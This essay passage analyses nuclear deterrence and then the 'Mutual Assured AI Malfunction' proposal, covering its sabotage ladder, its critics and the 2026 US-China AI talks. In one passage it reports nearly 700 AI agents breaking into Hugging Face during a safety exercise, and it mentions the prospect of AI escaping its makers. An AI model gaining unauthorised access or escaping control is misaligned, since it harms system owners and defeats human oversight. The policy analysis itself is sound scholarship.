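Mobile missiles and submarines depend on hiding, and Lieber and Press argue that hiding has become harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could send their data to commanders much faster. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol in some periods of the Cold War.

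In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) describe a model they had published ten years earlier of an American first strike on Russia. Similar calculations during the Cold War had shown that a disarming strike would fail, but they found that one could by then destroy even Russia's large arsenal. Accurate weapons would also allow a strike that produced very little fallout and killed far fewer civilians. They think the United States is deliberately seeking "strategic primacy", the ability to defeat any enemy's nuclear forces by combining nuclear strikes with conventional missiles, submarine hunting, cyberattacks and missile defences.

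Critics answered that Washington was trying to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press replied that officials who plan regional wars did not find their claim controversial, and that the government openly describes its work on defeating enemy weapons of mass destruction. They point out that an enemy whose weapons are defeated has lost its deterrent.

Waltz assumed that in a nuclear world no country would push another to total defeat. Lieber and Press are less confident, because leaders who lose a war to the United States can expect prison or death. Such leaders might use a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire, much as NATO planned to do if it was losing to the Warsaw Pact. A country that fears this will want to be able to destroy its enemy's weapons first, which gives the enemy more reason to worry about losing them.

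Their model shows that a disarming strike had become conceivable, but not that a president could count on one. The result holds only if the attacker has the right location for every target, the order reaches every crew, and the enemy does not fire in time. They concede that with enough time and motivation many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, conclude that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". It could still last a long time between rich countries that work to maintain it.

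### Why retaliation is still easier

In the roundtable, Glaser lists several advantages that the side trying to retaliate still has. Thermonuclear weapons destroy vast areas, and a wealthy country can afford many of them. A retaliating country needs to destroy only tens to a few hundred cities, industrial areas and other vital sites. It can also spread its weapons among silos, vehicles, submarines and aircraft, so an attacker has to solve several different problems at once.

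Larger arsenals are much harder to disarm. Suppose 100 surviving warheads are enough for retaliation. When each superpower had about 10,000 strategic warheads, an attacker had to destroy about 99 percent of the other side's to prevent retaliation. Against a force of 1,700 the attacker must destroy about 94 percent, and against one of 600 about 83 percent. This supports Lieber and Press's warning that deep cuts can make a disarming strike easier, as Schelling had argued in 1960. It also means that a country worried about its rival's accuracy can regain some safety by building more warheads.

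Glaser adds that a government can protect its own ability to retaliate without trying to destroy its rival's. Lieber and Press expect states to take any chance to disarm an enemy, but a rational state might decide that a partial advantage is not worth the arms race it would provoke, because a war would still destroy its cities.

Some optimists go further and hold, much as Brodie and Waltz did, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) describes this position. Like Brodie and Waltz's view, it is weak when a leader already expects war.

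Jervis conceded to his critics that he and Waltz had simply assumed that missiles, bombers and submarines would give both sides secure forces that were easy to maintain. He also admitted that American leaders had wanted to escape mutual vulnerability more than he had realised. But he maintained that when those leaders bargained with Moscow or faced a crisis, they thought about how much they could lose in absolute terms, and he saw nothing in the new evidence to contradict this.

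His defence relies on what leaders did in crises, but it is hard to tell from their behaviour why they were cautious. Henry Kissinger told colleagues in 1969 that he suspected the size of the Soviet Union's retaliatory force would affect a president's resolve. Jervis himself thought that the Reagan administration might have provoked the Soviet military more readily because it believed it had the upper hand, though he was waiting for the documents. If so, the balance of forces affected how states behaved even while neither side could have won a war.

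### The end of the treaty limits

For most of the period from 1972 to 2026, the United States and Russia had some agreed limits on their nuclear forces. The last agreement, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps. The Los Angeles Times, in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), reported that Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, and that President Trump had not taken up the offer.

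Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He also objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia answered that if China is included, Britain and France should be too. Fox News's *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that the United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each, with about 1,700 each deployed on strategic missiles and bombers. That is more than New START's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying a single warhead.

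China had over 600 warheads by early 2026, up from about 200 in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Estimates cited by Fox News put the total at about 1,000 by 2030. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, cite a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. If Chinese leaders feared that accurate American weapons and missile defences could leave them unable to retaliate, a larger force would be the obvious remedy. In that case, China's build-up is increasing mutual vulnerability between the two countries. But China could also have other motives, such as deterring the United States from fighting a war over Taiwan.

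The build-up also makes it harder to agree on limits. With two large arsenals, equal numbers were a simple goal. With three, the United States may want enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, while each of those countries may compare itself with the United States alone. No set of numbers can satisfy all three if each insists on matching the other two combined.

Trump also plans a missile defence called Golden Dome, with interceptors on the ground and in space. In May 2026 Russia and China said in a joint statement that it threatened global strategic stability (Gulf Today, 2026). The South China Morning Post reported that the two governments expected "serious negative consequences for international security". They have an interest in opposing any American missile defence, whether or not it would work. But they must also plan for it working better than expected, as Soviet planners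 did in the 1980s. One Soviet answer to Reagan's shield was a nuclear-armed torpedo able to cross an ocean, and Putin unveiled a version of it in 2018.

At the end of September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a successor to New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not mention reducing their arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* (2026).

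The 1985 statement helped prepare the way for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and the 1991 treaty that cut long-range forces. The five oldest nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022 (White House 2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The declaration is therefore good evidence that leaders want others to think they accept Jervis's main premise, but it does not limit the forces that might make that premise false.

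### How AI might expose hidden weapons

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think artificial intelligence is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. They discussed the question in a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). AI might help a country find and destroy all its rival's launchers at once, disable the network that carries the order to retaliate, or build a missile defence that works. If it did, they said, the leading country could threaten and dominate its adversaries as no state can today.

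Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could revive the disarming first strike, which might begin and end a great-power war within hours. AI might, for example, make submarines easier to find. A computer might be able to process thousands of hours of ocean noise at once and compare every faint sound with satellite images and past patrol routes, which a human analyst cannot do. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that a sufficiently advanced system could also detect slight temperature disturbances and wakes.

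But software can only use what the sensors have collected. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so satellites cannot see a submarine on patrol. Sound travels much further, but modern submarines are very quiet and the sea is noisy. If trackers lose contact with a submarine moving at five knots, after twelve hours it could be anywhere in a circle of about 39,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Switzerland.

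An attacker would also have to track every submarine at the same time. Suppose a country keeps four at sea, and AI gives its rival a 95 percent chance of tracking each one. The rival's chance of tracking all four is then 81 percent (0.95^4). To reach the 98 percent that the earlier illustration required, it would need about 99.5 percent for each. A single missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

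Missiles on trucks are easier to see, but they can move while the attacker's missiles are in flight. In half an hour, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can get anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a warhead wrecks launchers within three kilometres, the attacker needs about 44 warheads to cover that circle for one truck. A launcher that must stay on a few roads has fewer places to go, and an attacker who could redirect his missiles in flight would need far fewer warheads. Better tracking could make a large difference against missiles on trucks, especially those of a small country with few roads and no submarines.

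Hiding can improve as well. Russian and Ukrainian forces have used decoys that imitate the appearance and heat of real equipment, and AI will probably help make such deceptions harder to spot, according to the Modern War Institute essay. A country might send out underwater drones that sound like its missile submarines, or feed false images into an enemy's satellite data. Edward Geist, a nuclear policy specialist, argues that AI may therefore help nuclear deterrence hold by working as a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

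Geist's argument depends on hiders adopting these tools about as quickly as finders. If one country were years ahead, it might find the weapons before its rival had learned to disguise them. But its leaders would have to know they were ahead, and they could never rehearse the strike. A system might estimate with 99 percent confidence that it had located every launcher, but the president would have no record of past disarming strikes to check that estimate against.

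### Attacking the order or the missiles in flight

An attacker who could stop the order to retaliate would not need to find the weapons. The American command network consists of more than 250 separate systems on the ground, underwater, in the air and in space, according to the Modern War Institute essay. AI that was very good at finding flaws in software might break into several of these systems. But an attacker would need to block every route the order could take, and some countries have arranged to retaliate even if no order arrives. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

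Such arrangements show how the threat of an attack on command systems can be dangerous even if the attack would fail. Russia reportedly still has Perimetr. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Each measure makes retaliation more certain but gives leaders less chance to stop a mistaken launch. In Rodriguez's summary of the interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that even if AI never undermines deterrence, it could encourage arms races and riskier postures and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond.

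AI could also help a missile defence tell warheads from decoys and choose which interceptor to fire, but it could not put enough interceptors within range. Interceptors in low orbit circle the whole Earth, so at any moment most are too far from a launch site to reach a missile while its engines are burning. A country would therefore need many more in orbit than it expected to use, and an enemy could respond by launching more missiles at once from one place.

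McNamara feared that a country might use missile defence to block retaliation after its own first strike. Suppose an attacker destroys 95 percent of 1,700 warheads and its defences stop 90 percent of the rest. Eight or nine would still arrive. The attacker would have done far better than any military ever has, and would probably still lose several of its largest cities. Against a country with 100 warheads, the same performance would let through half a warhead on average. Small nuclear states therefore have much more to fear from these advances than Russia or China.

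### What it takes to keep mutual vulnerability

Jervis was right that the destructiveness of nuclear weapons gives the retaliating side a large and lasting advantage, but wrong to treat second-strike capability as something a great power could hardly lose once it had it. The Soviet Union spent a far larger share of its output on defense than the United States did, and still doubted its own second-strike capability. Mutual vulnerability is better understood as a condition that states have to maintain, at a cost that depends on what their rivals build. Rich countries with submarines and many warheads can probably afford this for decades, even against opponents with better AI, but countries with a few dozen missiles may not be able to.

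Deterrence is a less complete alternative to world government than Waltz supposed, because states that rely on it have to keep competing. Each round of competition brings a new chance that someone will misjudge the balance or shorten the time for checking a warning. A world state would also have a continuing task, since it would have to keep searching for hidden bombs. The continued competition is also a reason to doubt that the yearly risk of nuclear war will fall steadily on its own. Governments have lowered the danger before, by moving missiles into silos and submarines and by limiting defences, but in 2026 the United States, Russia and China are adding weapons or defences with no agreed limits between them.

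## 2025 and 2026: the proposal for mutual sabotage among AI powers

Winter-Levy and Lalwani asked whether AI could help a country find or disable its rival's nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worried more broadly that one country might build a superintelligence and use it to invent whatever weapons it needed. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that the great powers would sabotage each other's attempts to build one and that, knowing this, none would make a serious attempt. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

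Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the strategy in March 2025 and revised it in April. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems. MAIM is the part of the strategy that deals with the great powers. The other two parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI and the chips that run it away from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, which includes making more of those chips at home.

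### Why either outcome would threaten a rival

Suppose an American project is close to building a superintelligence and the Chinese government knows it. If the Americans stay in control of it, they may be able to dominate China. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as examples of what such a project might produce, and think it might free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. The speed at which a country with superhuman scientists could keep inventing weapons matters more than any single weapon. American promises to use the system peacefully would not reassure Beijing or Moscow.

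If the Americans lose control of the AI, the Chinese are still in danger, along with everybody else. Chinese leaders can therefore agree that China should stop the American project even if they disagree about whether the Americans would keep control.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most dangerous route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. In their example, developers create an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast, then run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of research would take a year. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. People would also have little time to check each new system before it began designing the next, so the developer would be more likely to lose control.

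A calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why a rival might act long before it was sure of the danger. Let q be the chance that the project would build a superintelligence, H the harm the rival would expect if it did, and S the harm the rival would expect from carrying out sabotage, including any reprisals. If the sabotage is sure to work, it is better than never acting whenever q × H is greater than S. If H is 100 times S, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough.

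But a rival has less reason to attack now if it can see how the project is going and expects to be able to stop it just as easily next month. Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would help governments keep the option of waiting.

### Why nobody would make the attempt

The argument for MAIM can be set out in five steps:

1. A project that comes close to superintelligence threatens the survival of rival states, whether or not its owner can control the result.
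2. Rival states can find out about such a project and sabotage it.
3. They would rather sabotage it than let it succeed.
4. Every government knows this, so it expects to lose any project that frightens its rivals enough.
5. No government therefore tries to gain a monopoly of superintelligence.

The evidence for the second step comes from how companies build AI today. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily underground. In their view, security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack might be enough to spy on most of the companies.

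A government could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that this would take three to five times as long as building them above ground, and the extra cost would leave less money for chips. Rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in once it opened.

MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial. If rival states can each sabotage the other's threatening AI projects before they are finished, neither has much reason to start one, even if nobody threatens to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja write that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation while MAIM "represents AI preemption", and they compare it to the American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

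### From spying to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, on which a state would climb higher only if the lower rungs had failed:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project to learn how far it has got and where it is vulnerable.
2. Agents or hackers secretly spoil the work. They might tamper with the training data or with the finished model, so that the system turns out worse than its builders expected.
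3. Hackers openly disrupt the project, for example by attacking the cooling system of a data centre or the power station that supplies it.
4. Armed forces physically attack the data centre.
5. The state threatens other things its rival values, or escalates the wider conflict between them.

The proposal's example of secret sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while making the machines seem to be failing on their own. Sabotage of an AI project could be hidden in a similar way, because training often goes wrong by itself. A company might spend weeks looking for a bug without realizing that a foreign agency had planted it, so its government might never have to decide how to respond.

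Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, since cheaper and quieter methods should work, and they write in an appendix that they are not advocating an attack. The higher rungs still matter to the argument, because a government that had protected its project against hackers would have to consider whether its rival might use missiles. On the last rung, a rival would attack more than the AI project, so deterrence by denial would give way to deterrence by punishment.

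### Keeping sabotage limited

A state whose power stations are failing may not know whether its rival wants to delay an AI project or begin a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, as nuclear rivals worked out the steps that might lead to a launch. Each side would then know which actions the other is prepared to take, and an attack on a cooling system, though still alarming, would be easier to interpret.

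They also want governments to get better at disabling AI projects with cyberattacks. A state with good hackers can stop a project without killing anyone, so it doesn't have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building the largest data centres far from cities in case they are bombed, much as the superpowers placed their missile silos in empty country. This nearly reverses Schelling's view that protecting the weapons mattered more than protecting the people, because MAIM requires AI projects to stay exposed to attack while allowing people to be kept as safe as geography permits.

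Because AI projects have to stay exposed to sabotage, protecting them too well could provoke a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to fortify their projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. A rival that saw a data centre being moved into a mountain would have to consider whether this was its last chance to stop the project.

Most data centres run ordinary services such as chatbots, so other measures would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand openness from each other, including inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to check where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An automated inspector might be able to report whether a site was breaking an agreement without revealing what else was on its computers.

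MAIM also depends on the states involved weighing consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues want strict controls on chip smuggling partly because a clearly declared escalation ladder would do little to deter an extremist group with its own large stock of chips.

### What they predict and what they recommend

In the first half of their case, Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as already the default, since AI powers have reason to fear each other's projects and are able to sabotage them. In their view, it requires no treaty, only that governments recognise their position.

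The declared ladder, remote data centres, better cyberattacks, inspections and chip controls are policies that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend because they think the default would otherwise be dangerous. A reader could accept that states will deter each other without help but reject these policies, perhaps because helping governments plan sabotage seems unwise. A reader could also doubt that claim and still think declared ladders and remote sites would be useful.

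The description of MAIM is also partly meant to persuade. A state that doesn't expect sabotage won't be deterred by it, so the description becomes more accurate as more officials believe it. If American officials read that China would sabotage a race for superintelligence and find this plausible, the prediction has already had some of its intended effect, whatever Chinese officials had been planning.

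### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with three other strategies. One is to leave AI developers alone, with no required safety tests, no limits on selling chips, and free release of the most capable models. They argue that this is not a national security strategy at all, because it would give hostile states and terrorists the same capabilities.

Another is a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers would stop now or when tests showed that an AI had become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger the pause, such as hacking. Without a way to check on the others, each government would suspect them of secret work and carry on. They add that states will break a treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. Dunn said much the same about atomic weapons in 1946.

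The remaining option is a race for monopoly. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as humans. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such a project as a large compound in the American desert that satellites could easily watch. They think China would not wait for the United States either to gain control of the world or to lose control of the AI, so a project meant to make the United States safe would invite attack.

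All the powers could also hold a monopoly jointly. Some people have proposed an international laboratory for advanced AI, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this idea to the Baruch Plan and pass over it quickly, noting that it has attracted less interest from policymakers. That is a fair account of the politics, but a lack of interest doesn't show that a joint laboratory would fail if governments wanted one, and the paper doesn't discuss whether it could succeed where the atomic authority proposed in 1946 did not.

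### A stalemate with an end

Waltz thought deterrence could take the place of world government indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues claim less for MAIM, which they hope would delay superintelligence while countries grow richer from less dangerous AI and relations between them improve. The powers might then allow a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, taking few risks and agreeing beforehand on how to share the benefits.

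Hendrycks and Khoja also present MAIM as temporary. They want it to hold off the most dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify more reliably. At first each state would rely on its own spies and hackers, and inspections would gradually take over some of that work. Hendrycks and Khoja call the tools of MAIM the "scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements".

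MAIM is closer to Brodie's 1946 view of retaliation as a way to gain time than to Waltz's view. Supervision at the end of the stalemate would need a shared institution with access to the world's most advanced AI projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say this institution would have to be a world state, and nothing in their argument suggests they want one. Supervision of a single technology could be much narrower than a world state's control of all major weapons, and the member states might enforce it by threatening to sabotage anyone who broke the rules. Fox's 1946 plan for retaliation without a vote also relied on the states themselves for enforcement, in place of a police force.

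Even with MAIM, states would therefore still need common rules about superintelligence. MAIM offers a way to manage without them for a time and to enforce them once they exist. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say who would decide that relations had improved enough to begin the supervised recursion, or what would happen if one great power thought they had and another disagreed.

### How the proposal changed

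The proposal quickly drew criticism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several writers who doubted that threats of sabotage would work or feared that they would lead to preventive war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, answered critics in a September 2025 essay. Khoja thinks it "perhaps does a better job" than the original paper of arguing for AI deterrence.

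The essay keeps the main argument but is more definite about when sabotage would be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as the activity most worth deterring. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation entirely by themselves. They also say that others could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make the sabotage a form of self-defence. By this standard, using AI to help with research would not justify sabotage, but if researchers handed over their work gradually, outsiders could find it hard to tell when the threshold had been crossed.

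Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay warning that superintelligence was arriving and that people could hardly expect to control a system a thousand times more capable than they were. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he called on the whole AI industry to leave its "default path" and ruled out a "handover" of society to AI. He was asking companies to change course voluntarily, whereas MAIM relies on threats from states.

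### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, has urged American policymakers to put the strategy into action. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have endorsed MAIM in public. That is unsurprising, because a government that announced a policy of sabotaging foreign data centres would in effect be admitting to any unexplained failure in one. Both governments may be preparing for sabotage in secret, but in public they have discussed how to warn each other about accidents.

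When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept using the term "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported.

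An incident that July had shown why such a channel might be useful. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. But each government would first have to make its AI companies report such incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on.

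A channel like this could also make MAIM less dangerous. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect sabotage, and a prompt warning from Washington could help them see it as an accident. But they might not believe the warning, because a government that had sabotaged the data centre would have reason to send the same message.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release, and that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would give each government some insight into how the other judges danger, but not the kind of openness Hendrycks and colleagues want,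 which would show each government what the other is building.

A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

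Bessent announced on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to keep a human involved in the decision to launch any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would matter most for nuclear weapons, because if a computer could order a launch, someone like Petrov would have no chance to doubt a warning of attack. It doesn't limit how capable either country's AI can become.

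The two governments are still competing on that question. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. MAIM would allow a lead short of a monopoly, as long as rivals could tolerate it. Neither government has said publicly how large a lead it would tolerate or what it would do if the other exceeded that limit. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

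## Whether AI deterrence meets the conditions that nuclear deterrence met

By April 2025, a month after the proposal appeared, critics were comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney listed seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective, and thought MAIM lacked four of them and might lack the other three. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, used its own checklist and also found that MAIM fell short.

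Hendrycks and Khoja replied that such comparisons are mostly unhelpful. They think critics shouldn't judge MAIM by standards meant for retaliation, because nuclear deterrence has lasted even though events have strained its assumptions, and because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance. MAIM need not copy every feature of nuclear deterrence. But most of the eight conditions that came out of the nuclear debates of 1950 to 1972 concern problems that any threat has, such as whether the state making it can carry it out and whether anyone gains by acting early. MAIM has to solve these problems too, though it may do so differently.

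### Responding in time

Nuclear deterrence requires that enough weapons survive a surprise attack, and that they can then receive an order and reach the attacker. The superpowers met these two conditions with silos and submarines. A submarine commander could still destroy the attacker's cities a week after the war began.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, assumes that states can sabotage a rival's AI project while it is under way. This is plausible, since a state keeps its hackers and missiles when its rival starts training a new model. But Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked its project could then block any attack, so one way to escape the threat would be to race faster. He also writes that MAIM "inverts the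 true logic" of Cold War deterrence. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes such strikes a policy.

The two kinds of deterrence differ mainly in when a state must carry out its threat. Nuclear retaliation comes after the forbidden act, and governments build their forces to survive that act. Sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before a superintelligence exists and may be impossible afterwards. A state that misses the project's last months may therefore have no effective threat left, whereas a nuclear power that misses the first warning of an attack can still punish the attacker.

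The loser of an AI race might still have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think a country could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a rival with superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon also expects that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear force, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If they are right, the loser could still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to risk war to stop the race. If they are wrong, the loser could no longer rely on nuclear weapons after the race, and sabotaging its rival's AI beforehand would have been its last chance. MAIM is therefore most needed in that second case, because a response after the race would be useless. An AI that escapes its makers is a separate danger, because nuclear retaliation would not deter such an AI in either case.

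### How much sabotage can stop

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers measure a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. AI hardware varies from site to site, and operators who notice an attack can switch off the power. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

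Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, doubted that the threat was credible. They argued, in Mazarr's later summary, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

The number of targets matters because under MAIM the state that relies on deterrence must stop every dangerous project, whereas in the nuclear case it is the attacker who has to succeed every time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models. If twelve projects were dangerous and a saboteur had an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each, it would have only about a 54 percent chance of stopping them all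 (0.95^12). Blocking the supply of advanced chips would slow many projects at once.

Sabotage also achieves little when the rivals are close together. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If China set the leading American project back by six months, the two countries would be level. If the Chinese project then kept going, the American government would have as much reason to sabotage it as China had to sabotage the American one. Unless the saboteur also stops its own work, the world reaches the same danger about six months later.

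Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled this rivalry for RAND. In the simplest version, a single round between the United States and China, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The model has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would gain by changing alone, but that equilibrium is constant sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped instead for a peace in which the threat of sabotage would make actual sabotage unnecessary. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong essay, claims that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium.

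A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that a small gap also makes the danger smaller, because the threat to a state depends on how far ahead its rival is. On this view, even stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage, since it closes the gap. The danger returns if progress speeds up so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Sabotage could push a rival towards less risky methods, and the threat of it could make the rival spend money on protection instead of research. This is the strongest defence of sabotage that only delays a rival. But a government that expects only a delay has less reason to abandon the race.

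### A prize larger than the penalty

The loss from nuclear retaliation would be much larger than the gain from any victory. By the earlier formula, a gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is above L / (G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. In the nuclear example, the chance had to be above 98 percent.

A government deciding whether to race for superintelligence may stand to gain much more than it could lose. Suppose it gains 50 if it wins and loses 1 if rivals stop its project. Racing is then worthwhile at any chance of success above about 2 percent (1/51). If the loss is 50, the threshold rises to 50 percent. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to its owner, but they show that a threat to stop a state's project, with no further punishment, must be almost certain to succeed if it is to deter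 the state.

The penalty for racing could be close to nothing. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state loses "essentially the same" thing, its project, whether it halts the project itself or a rival sabotages it. A government that expects sabotage might therefore decide that it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would also have to pay for protection and face stronger attacks if it refused to negotiate. They doubt that a government which expected all this would race anyway.

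MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might not make a huge investment they expected to lose. But it thinks a threat strong enough to outweigh the prospect of world dominance would have to include attacks on targets other than AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

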